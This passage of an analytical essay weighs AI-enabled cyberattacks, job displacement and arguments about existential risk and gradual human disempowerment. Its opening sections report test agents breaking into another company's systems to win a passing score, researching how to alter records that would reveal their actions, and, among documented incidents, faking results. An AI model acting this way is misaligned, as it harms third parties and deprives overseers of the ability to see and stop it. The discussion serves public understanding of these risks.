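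*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* is based on six days at OpenAI, which chose the period the investigators could study and could remove confidential information from their report. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents, far too much to read, and relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They took no payment and stand by their conclusions. A reader who commented on the forum version still thought OpenAI's terms were too restrictive, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has after a crash.

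The incident was not unique. By September, Anthropic had found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. These cover a wide range of conduct, including faked results and other departures from what users wanted, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

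Before these cases, a company could treat security exposure mainly as a problem of bad customers, which it could reduce by detecting and banning them, as Anthropic did after the espionage campaign. But banning customers does not address the risk from an agent that the company itself is testing. Some specialists nevertheless see ordinary engineering failures in these cases. OpenAI had removed safeguards for the test, and the agents communicated through a shared internal tool that did not keep its users apart. A careful engineer could have fixed that flaw without a theory of AI motives.

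Others think this explanation is incomplete. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. (It also says thousands of agents were on the message board, many more than the investigators counted.) The researchers' view is a forecast, but the incident gives it some support. Pressure to get a passing score was enough to cause an attack, with no malicious person involved and no aim as ambitious as seizing power. Developers use such scores constantly, so stronger controls would have to work every time to prevent similar attacks.

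The incident did not meet this debate's usual definition of loss of control. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended, which suggests that people could still have stopped them. But people can stop an agent only if they notice what it is doing, and these agents had done extensive research into altering the records that would show it. The disguised actions are therefore more relevant to loss of control than the break-in, which a human hacker could have carried out. They are evidence that agents can undermine oversight while pursuing a narrow task. Whether such failures could grow into an existential catastrophe depends on further assumptions.

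### What have the attacks cost?

These investigations measured activity and ability, but none estimated victims' losses from AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic counted targets and intrusions, the AI Security Institute counted completed steps, and METR's investigators counted agents and messages.

Counts of attackers are a poor measure of how many attacks occur. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and related reports, attaches one tracked-group label to Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 and 37 to the company's misuse report of September 2026. The increase may reflect more attacks, better detection, or the later report's wider scope.

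Even complete records of fraud would not settle which losses to attribute to AI. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write the messages in 1,000 frauds that cost victims $10 million in total. If 900 of those frauds, costing $9 million, would have worked with messages the criminals wrote themselves, AI was involved in $10 million of losses but caused only $1 million. A journalist could call either figure the cost of AI fraud. Evidence that criminals use AI therefore does not show how much more money they take because of it.

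### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

In its espionage report, Anthropic argued that it should keep developing models that people can use for attacks because the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its investigators had used Claude to analyse the large amounts of data from the case. Anthropic sells the product it recommends, but the AI Security Institute also notes that defenders have made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws.

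Finding a software flaw protects people only if someone then repairs it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain why people in computer security have usually favoured publishing flaws: programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the problem completely, and automatic updates distribute the repair. They warn that AI researchers borrowed this reasoning for cases where it may not hold. Richard Socher of the software company Salesforce first criticised the delayed release of GPT-2 because he thought such models were not dangerous. He later defended publishing his own team's model, arguing that such models were dangerous and that defenders needed access. His later argument works only if access leads to a defence, and a software update can't stop people from believing convincing lies.

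The balance also depends on the victim. Brundage and colleagues expected governments and large corporations to adopt new defences first because they have the most to lose, and thought this made the most destructive attacks the least likely. Small firms, poorer states and individuals would have to wait until someone built protection into the products they already used or offered it cheaply.

In an invented example, a defender's AI finds a flaw in widely used software, and the manufacturer issues a repair 14 days later. On day 30, attackers obtain a model that can find the same flaw. A bank that installed the repair at once is already safe. A hospital that waits until day 90, because it must first check that its medical equipment still works, is open to attack for 60 days, even though the defenders had the better tool throughout. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview would help the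 hospital only if the restriction delayed attackers by another two months or the hospital used the time to install repairs faster. For now, the institute mostly advises organisations to take familiar measures, such as regular updates, strict access control and thorough logs.

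## How did economists judge warnings of mass job replacement?

Economists have an advantage over security researchers because they can use monthly job counts from governments and payroll firms instead of relying on AI companies' claims. However, these counts do not show why a job disappeared. Economists long doubted predictions of mass job loss from AI, partly because similar warnings had failed before. By April 2026 some had become less dismissive, according to The Star's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026).

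### Earlier warnings about automation

In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a pioneer of automatic control, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Auto Workers union, to warn that computers would lead to factories without employees. He expected a critical situation within ten to twenty years. In 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". They argued that automated machines could produce almost unlimited goods with ever fewer workers, so wages would no longer be a workable way to distribute income. They wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

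Unemployment in the United States then fell, from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969. In 1966, a federal commission whose members included Reuther and the economist Robert Solow accepted that machines eliminated particular jobs, but blamed the earlier high unemployment on spending that had not kept up with rising productivity and a growing workforce. Wiener's warning was more accurate about factory jobs than about unemployment. Manufacturing employed roughly three in ten American workers around 1950 and employs fewer than one in ten today, though foreign competition also contributed.

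In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other researchers judged whether computers could do 70 occupations, and a statistical model extended these judgements to 702. The estimate was of what might become technically possible, but people often misquoted it as a forecast of unemployment.

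American employers have since added roughly 20 million jobs. Economists working with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explained part of the difference by looking at tasks within jobs. Workers in an "automatable" occupation often do things that machines cannot, such as dealing with an upset customer. On that basis, the economists estimated that 9 per cent of American jobs were at high risk.

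Atkinson (2025), in *No, AI Robots Won't Take All Our Jobs*, cites the 47 per cent estimate as one of many warnings about the end of employment, and argues that people adapted to earlier disruptions. This record is a good reason to ask forecasters why AI should be different, but weaker evidence that it will not be, because every earlier machine left most tasks to people.

### How automation can raise employment

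Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out the usual account in a 2019 article, "Automation and new tasks", which recent studies such as *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) still cite. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and distinguish three effects of automation:

1. Machines take over some tasks, which reduces the need for workers.
2. Production becomes cheaper, so customers buy more, and firms need more people for the remaining tasks.
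3. New tasks appear that people do better than machines, such as checking an AI system's work.

The total effect depends on which of these is larger. In an invented example, 100 people each produce one unit of a service a month, and customers pay $100 per unit. AI then does 40 per cent of the tasks at almost no cost, so each unit needs 60 per cent as much human work, and competition reduces the price to $60.

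| | Before AI | Payroll processing, after AI | Custom software, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $100 | $60 | $60 |
| Units that customers buy | 100 | 120 | 200 |
| Customers' total spending | $10,000 | $7,200 | $12,000 |
| Workers | 100 | 72 | 120 |

Payroll processing and custom software both have a job exposure of 40 per cent. A firm has only so many employees to pay, so cheaper payroll processing attracts little extra business and 28 people lose their jobs. Many firms that could not afford custom software at $100 will buy it at $60, so employment rises by 20. Employment stays the same if customers buy 67 per cent more, which also leaves their total spending unchanged.

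The example leaves out new tasks, and it assumes that customers receive the whole saving at once. If the firm keeps the price at $100, customers have no reason to buy more, and 40 workers lose their jobs while the owners' profits rise. Nothing in the model guarantees that the gains will match the losses. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before their article, automation displaced American workers faster than it had earlier, while new tasks appeared more slowly.

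### Amodei's forecast and the replies

In May 2025 Dario Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He said "could" and gave no probability, so no outcome would strictly prove him wrong. A rise in unemployment from 4 to 10 per cent would put about 10 million more Americans out of work. Axios described a sequence in which firms stop creating jobs, then leave vacancies unfilled, and finally replace existing staff with AI agents.

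Amodei's account of the danger has changed several times since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*, reports that in May 2026 Amodei said automating 90 per cent of a job could leave everyone doing the other 10 per cent and producing ten times as much. By the reasoning in the invented example, employment would then fall unless customers bought ten times as much, which is conceivable for software but not for tax returns. A month later Amodei was again warning of lasting job loss and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

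Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, replied that such forecasts may underestimate how complex many office jobs are. Displacement depends on how organisations adopt AI, whether new jobs appear and how wages respond, according to Kashmir Reader's *Nobel economist challenges Anthropic CEO’s ‘white-collar bloodbath’ prediction* (2026). Yann LeCun told the public to listen to economists, naming Acemoglu, Erik Brynjolfsson and David Autor among others, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Dario Is Wrong* reports. Economists disagree, so this advice does not settle much. The Carnegie Endowment sorts participants in the debate by when they expect AI to do many tasks reliably and how much job creation they expect. It places Acemoglu among "the patient", Autor, with a qualification, among "the excited", and the economist Anton Korinek, like Amodei, among "the alarmed".

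In July 2026 Peter McCrory, head of economics at Amodei's company, Anthropic, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, which stood at 4.2 per cent in June. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened more for workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Claude than for other workers. McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast period ends almost three years later, so both men could still be right, though a large rise would have to come quickly. McCrory also acknowledged that hiring of young workers had weakened in jobs with high exposure to AI.

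### The fall in young workers' employment

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, give the best-known evidence of this. They analysed records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and divided occupations into five equal groups by job exposure. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (89 divided by 110 is 0.81).

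Total employment for young people fell by only about 2 per cent, although news reports can easily present the 19 per cent gap as a fall in their employment. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them do tasks.

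Critics proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several such explanations by comparing the occupations with the highest and lowest job exposure, after adjusting for other differences between them. These are the results for workers aged 22 to 25 at firms with records since 2018:

| Adjustment | Employment shortfall in jobs with the highest job exposure |
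|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, but adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a gain of about 3 points to a loss of about 19, so the data are compatible with both no effect and the whole original gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that adjusting for education may remove part of the effect they want to measure, because AI is good at the written knowledge that colleges teach. They also acknowledge that the two kinds of occupation were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

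### Remote work as a rival explanation

In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler argue that researchers have blamed AI too soon. They used records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the ones that AI can help with. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so a study that looks only at AI may attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

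Remote work could plausibly harm beginners, who need supervision and learn by watching colleagues. When Lambert and Schindler examined remote work and AI separately, a large difference in either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires going to junior workers by 2025. When they examined them together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

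The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, which suggested to him that something else caused the decline. Employ America's *Don’t Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* reports that only 3.7 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they used AI.

Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work and still found a shortfall of 15 points. Lambert and Schindler measure how firms in four countries divided new jobs between junior and senior workers up to 2025, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure how many young Americans had jobs in each occupation up to mid-2026. Neither study rules out that remote work began the decline and AI continued it. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*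 suggests the two are connected, because managers who split junior work into separate tasks for people at home also made it easier to give to AI.

### Newer results

The college graduates of 2026 entered the job market when far more firms were using AI than before. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. Their unemployment rate in June, July and August did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates, or with young people without degrees. Including those who wanted a job but were not looking for one made the rate almost 2 percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

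This counts against an abrupt collapse in graduate employment, but it is weaker evidence about a gradual decline, because earlier summers may already include some effect of AI. The unemployment rate also misses graduates who take jobs outside the field they wanted, which matters a great deal to young workers. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café isn't counted as unemployed in Fairlie and Wu's figures, while the ADP data do reflect her absence from programming.

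The latest results are somewhat more worrying. In a November commentary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) finds that unemployment has risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations do not lose their jobs more often, but they take longer to find new ones. McCrory had found no such difference in July, but he classified jobs by what people actually automate with one company's model, while Kaymak classified them by what AI is capable of doing.

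Goldman Sachs reached a similar result for laid-off workers, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Those whom AI had probably displaced took about a month longer to find work than the others and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be without a job a year later. Goldman Sachs inferred displacement from the worker's occupation, the use of AI in the industry and whether the employer had abolished the post, since the survey had no question about whether AI had caused a job loss. Workers aged 35 or over took longest to return to full-time work.

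*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The share of American businesses using AI had risen from 3.7 per cent to 25 per cent by December 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs Against 319,000 Data Centre Construction* (2026). This exaggerates the growth because the Census Bureau broadened its survey question in November 2025. The share is also a poor measure of how many workers AI affects, because a bakery and a large bank each count as one business, and employees may use AI without their employer reporting it.

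Layoff announcements are worse evidence. IBTimes UK reports that employers blamed AI for 1,265 job cuts in October 2026 and 20,992 in November, but the technology could not have changed enough in a month to explain that increase. The total for the first eleven months of the year was 142,393, little more than 1 per cent of the 10 million additional unemployed implied by the lower end of Amodei's forecast. Unemployment in November was 4 per cent. Layoff announcements also miss people whom firms never hired, the group in which several of these studies find the damage.

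### What if AI could do nearly all work?

None of these results can show what would happen if AI could do nearly every task. In the invented example, AI did 40 per cent of the work, and employment could rise because people were still needed for the other 60 per cent. If AI did all the work, demand for software could grow a hundredfold without creating any programming jobs. Employment might therefore hold steady or rise for years as AI improves, then fall steeply when it takes over the last tasks. Healthy employment figures in 2026 are as consistent with that future as with one in which AI remains an assistant.

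Economists and AI developers therefore disagree about AI's economic effects as well as the speed of progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it will arrive. Their sample included 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public.

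The economists expected most American adults to remain in the workforce even if AI progresses rapidly. In 2025, 62.6 per cent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* reports that the economists' median forecast for 2050 was 59.2 per cent if AI progresses slowly and 55 per cent if it progresses rapidly. The difference of about 4 percentage points between the two forecasts is a better measure of AI's expected effect than the fall from 2025, because an ageing population would lower participation anyway. The range under rapid progress was wide, from 45.5 to 61 per cent. The experts in the Delphi study, who saw a real chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment by 2030, seem more worried than the economists.

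A few economists have modelled what happens if machines can do all work. In a 2024 paper on the transition to human-level AI, Korinek and Donghyun Suh found that wages can keep rising as long as enough tasks remain beyond machines and investment keeps pace with automation, but that wages collapse if machines can do everything. Restrepo reached a less bleak result in 2025. In his model, people's pay settles at the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, while labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

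Some economists object that people would always keep some work, because computing power is limited and would be used where it is most valuable. Even if they are right, that work might not pay a decent wage. If a machine costs $1 an hour and does everything a clerk does, no employer will pay the clerk more than $1 an hour for the same work. Full employment at that wage would still be labour replacement. Customers may prefer people for some services, such as childcare or live music, but nobody knows how many jobs that preference could support.

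The two cases call for different policies. Experts surveyed by Karger and colleagues strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, which makes sense while there are still occupations to retrain for. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents, wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services. Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue that if wages fall far enough, people will need income from widely shared ownership of capital or from public benefits. They add that governments might still encourage work if it helps keep societies connected and politically stable.

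In April 2025 the AI researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had worked at the research institute Epoch AI, announced Mechanize, a company with the stated aim of automating all work. It builds simulated workplaces where developers can train AI agents to do office tasks. Barnett has also modelled how automation could push wages below subsistence level.

Many people who work on AI safety reacted badly to the announcement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said he respected the founders' earlier research but thought that automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, took the announcement as a sign that Epoch's research had been helping developers build more capable AI.

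Besiroglu answered the economic objection by predicting enormous growth and pointing out that people also receive income from rents, dividends and government benefits. But dividends would replace wages only for people with substantial investments, and everyone else would depend on governments continuing to support them when their work was no longer needed.

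## Can security failures and job replacement lead to existential catastrophe?

If AI made people's work unnecessary, they would depend on governments that might not need them either. Some researchers think this dependence could lead to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, while others describe how cyberattacks could lead to catastrophe. If either group is right, ranking each harm separately is misleading, because a moderate harm can make a much worse one more likely.

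### One overwhelming event or many smaller ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive existential risk is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event, usually caused by a superintelligence. The standard example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. Accumulative existential risk is the risk that many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. This could happen without any single AI system being very powerful.

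Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes needed for a proper universal basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have destroyed much of the public's trust, and criminals have hijacked household devices in large numbers. The catastrophe then unfolds in six steps:

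1. An AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents.
2. The blackouts interrupt essential services, and financial markets that AI had already made unstable collapse.
3. The economic losses lead to protests and riots.
4. Disinformation deepens the divisions and hampers attempts to restore order, while AI systems in healthcare and communications also fail.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to respond together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
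6. Civilisation may collapse irreversibly.

In this scenario, security exposure triggers the crisis, and job loss makes society less able to withstand it. In an invented example, if each of the five transitions after the attack has a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 3 per cent. If unemployment and distrust raise each chance to 80 per cent, the total rises to about 33 per cent, so an effect that looks modest at each step can make the outcome about ten times as likely.

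The early steps have precedents, such as the failure of one power station spreading through an electrical grid, but the last step has none. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of disruption from COVID-19 showed. But the pandemic is better evidence that disruption spreads than that it lasts, because trade and ordinary life resumed. Her definition of an existential catastrophe includes irreversible collapse, even if some people survive it.

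She also answers the objection that nobody could predict such a complex set of causes. She argues that this complexity is a reason to monitor how harms combine, as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. This is sensible advice, but regulators would need to know what level of disruption is dangerous, and she leaves setting those thresholds to later research.

### Existing AI as a "risk factor"

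In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest claim that AI which already existed in 2022 could be an "existential risk factor" in several ways. The term comes from Toby Ord and means anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or people less able to respond to one, without being such a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is an example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear weapons.

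| What AI affects | How this could raise existential risk |
|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | An arms race makes nuclear or biological war more likely and encourages developers to neglect safety |
| Public information | Social media algorithms spread falsehoods, which weakens the response to pandemics and climate change |
| Biological research | Malicious users design dangerous pathogens |
| State surveillance | A repressive regime becomes stable enough to last |
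| Corporate power | Lobbying makes governments less able to deal with serious dangers |
| Energy use | Training large models adds to carbon emissions |

These pathways differ greatly in strength. There is some evidence for the link from social media to a poorer pandemic response, since false claims about vaccines circulated widely during COVID-19. The link from training AI models to climate catastrophe is weak at the scale the paper considers. Its example is a model whose training emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year.

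Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not treat cybersecurity as a primary risk factor. They think it matters only through its effect on relations between states. For instance, AI could make attacking easier than defending and so raise tension between nuclear powers. None of the pathways they describe involves job loss. Kasirzadeh gives both security failures and job loss a larger role. These researchers agree that present harms can contribute to existential risk but disagree about which ones do.

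The argument establishes that a risk factor makes catastrophe more likely, but not by how much. A risk factor might double the chance of nuclear war or raise it by a thousandth. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call any comparison based on counting their pathways "speculative at best". They also leave out most of the ways AI could reduce existential risk, such as helping to develop vaccines, so their paper cannot show whether the net effect is harmful.

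### How people might lose power without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to existential catastrophe that requires no cyberattack and no hostile machine. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of national output, and workers' pay equals about 60 per cent. The paper cites "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens, as evidence that governments become less responsive when they need people less.

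One objection is that votes and laws can protect people whom the economy does not need. Democracies pay pensions to people who will never work again. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues reply that votes and laws also work through people. If politicians rely on AI to draft and interpret legislation, elections may continue but decide less and less. A government could also replace police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines built to obey. This reply shows only that legal protection could weaken. Norway suggests that strong institutions help if they are in place first, but it is an incomplete test because the Norwegian state still needs its people's work and taxes.

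The next premise is that AI will eventually do nearly every task, so people will no longer be needed. Firms can copy an AI system cheaply and run it all night, without paying a minimum wage or social security contributions. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to acquire, which would speed up the replacement. Even if AI does nearly every task, people could keep their influence as owners of AI companies, or through a government that taxes AI and shares out the proceeds.

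On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. On redistribution, they argue that citizens who depend on the state for support give it leverage over them, just as it stops depending on their taxes. The redistribution argument is stronger. The aristocrats lost their dominance to other people, and many stayed rich, so their history does not show that owners as a class would lose all influence to machines.

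Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose power relative to AI, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to live. In an invented example of the first, people receive $60 trillion of a $100 trillion world economy. The economy then grows to $2,000 trillion, of which people receive $120 trillion. They are twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, and most economic activity no longer responds to what they want. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* models a chain of events of this second kind, in which displaced workers cannot meet basic needs, and concludes that much of the risk management would consist of meeting those needs. The distinction matters because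 such support would prevent destitution but not the loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues next argue that people could lose influence to AI without anyone planning it. Each firm adopts AI to keep up with competitors, each state to keep up with rivals, and each person because it is useful. This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. They argue that voters who notice the change can elect a government that regulates companies, but companies can also use their money to influence government policy and popular attitudes, as the tobacco industry did. A country that limits AI on its own may also fall behind those that do not.

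In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds this answer inadequate. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes matters worse and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank, and the expectation of mass unemployment could cause strikes, bans or new political movements long before the jobs disappear.

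The charge is slightly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and explain how AI surveillance might suppress it. But they say little about the early years, when resistance has its best chance because firms and governments still need workers and a strike would still hurt. Jedlička's alternative is not entirely reassuring either, because he thinks the conflict that AI provokes could itself be among the most serious disruptions and might start before any very advanced system exists.

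The final premise is that the loss would be permanent. Tyrannies have fallen before, often because soldiers changed sides or the economy failed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that every past regime relied on people, which limited how badly it could treat them and for how long. A state with automated police and an automated economy would lack that limit. This is a good reason to think recovery would be harder than in the past, but it does not show that recovery would be impossible. Permanent loss would also require the machines to keep running indefinitely and rival states never to intervene.

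Kulveit and colleagues give no probability for the outcome, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50 per cent chance that people will gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction. They think people can still intervene, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue. However, they expect such measures mostly to delay the process, and they say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

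### From a cyberattack to loss of control

Security failures need more steps to lead to the same outcome. Attackers must first be able to disable infrastructure on a large scale. One objection is that engineers isolate damaged parts of a grid and restart the rest, and that separate networks rarely share every weakness. Kasirzadeh responds with a scenario in which many systems fail at once, so the people who would repair the grid cannot rely on telephones, hospitals or public order. This makes the disaster worse but also less likely, because several failures must coincide.

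Her chain of events ends in war and collapse, and it would take more than a blackout to make AI uncontrollable. Damaged networks might prevent operators from seeing or stopping AI agents, although the agents need electricity and networks too. Or governments might hand emergency decisions to AI because people react too slowly, and then never take them back. Kulveit and colleagues expect military competition to put similar pressure on states. Without such a handover, cyberattacks could more plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe in the way Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, by bringing nuclear powers closer to war.

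### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary social processes would interrupt most of these chains of events. They also class electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" first argues that adoption is slow. Inventing a method, building a product and changing how people work are separate stages, and the last can take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One widely sold tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction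 to infection, missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in control of AI. They think a growing share of jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Engineers already know how to limit a system's access to what its task requires and how to stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new curbs such as automatic trading halts.

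Their third argument is for resilience. They would strengthen whatever an attacker might target, for example with better email filters and checks on orders for biological materials, rather than try to build a model that nobody can misuse. The same measures would help against an AI system with goals of its own. They acknowledge that AI may cause mass job losses in some occupations, greater inequality and a decline in democracy. They compare these dangers with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but consider them "unlikely to be existential". In slides on the same work, Narayanan sums up the world's preparation for catastrophic risks as "We have work to do but we're on track".

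Resilience is a good answer to Kasirzadeh, whose argument depends on one failure spreading to the next. Slow adoption is a weaker answer to Kulveit and colleagues, who already assume that change is gradual. It gives people time to respond, but doesn't determine whether they will still be needed in the end. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

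The two sides therefore differ mainly over control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a firm that has a person approve every AI decision will lose to less careful competitors, but they expect cheaper forms of oversight to survive. They may well be right, but disempowerment could still follow. If a firm replaces ninety-nine of its hundred clerks with AI systems and keeps one to supervise them, it still controls its AI, but the ninety-nine have lost their power to strike. Employers' oversight protects against accidents, but the public keeps its influence only if enough people remain necessary or if laws and votes make up for the influence they lose as workers.

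Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis of arms races and do not try to predict what comes after the advanced but controllable AI they describe. Their essay therefore does little to rule out the paths to existential catastrophe that involve war.

### What the events of 2026 can settle

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are evidence against one part of the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while they develop it, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. They also expected a system that pursues its instructions recklessly to fail early tests and be redesigned. The tests exposed the behaviour, but only after it had harmed another company. These cases show that developers sometimes fail to use precautions they know about. They are not evidence about cascading collapse, because no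 power grid failed and people could still stop the agents.

The British government's tests of AI's hacking ability cover only the first step of the cyber route. They suggest that AI can take over a weakly defended network, but not that the damage would spread to other networks or outlast repairs.

Employment data are even less decisive. The absence of widespread job loss fits the slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. It also fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who draw on Korinek and Suh's model, in which wages can rise before they collapse. Reports that AI is speeding up AI research are also inconclusive, since Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster research does not directly make hospitals or factories adopt AI faster.

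Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measurements, which would track AI's share of the economy separately from that of workers and owners, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and AI's role in courts and security forces. If people's share of income fell for years while governments remained as responsive as before, Kulveit and colleagues' first premise would look doubtful. If governments also became less responsive, Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence would be harder to defend.

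### Do these arguments put the harms on one scale?

Kasirzadeh presents accumulative risk as a way to unify the study of social and existential risks. The concept does connect their causes, but ranking the harms on a common scale would also require estimates of how much each one adds to the chance of catastrophe. None of these papers gives such estimates, and a small change in a guess could reverse the ranking, as it could with guesses about the probability of extinction itself.

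The arguments therefore show that some harms could cause or worsen others, but do not establish how the harms rank. They can still help in choosing precautions. A power grid that recovers quickly protects people from ordinary criminals, whether or not it would also help prevent a collapse. Support for displaced workers would relieve hardship now. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to design that support so that recipients keep some power over the government that pays them.

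Some harms are not plausibly part of any of these chains, and Kasirzadeh notes that not every social risk has existential implications. A woman denied a loan because of biased software suffers a real injustice, even if it does not weaken civilisation.

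## Does talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

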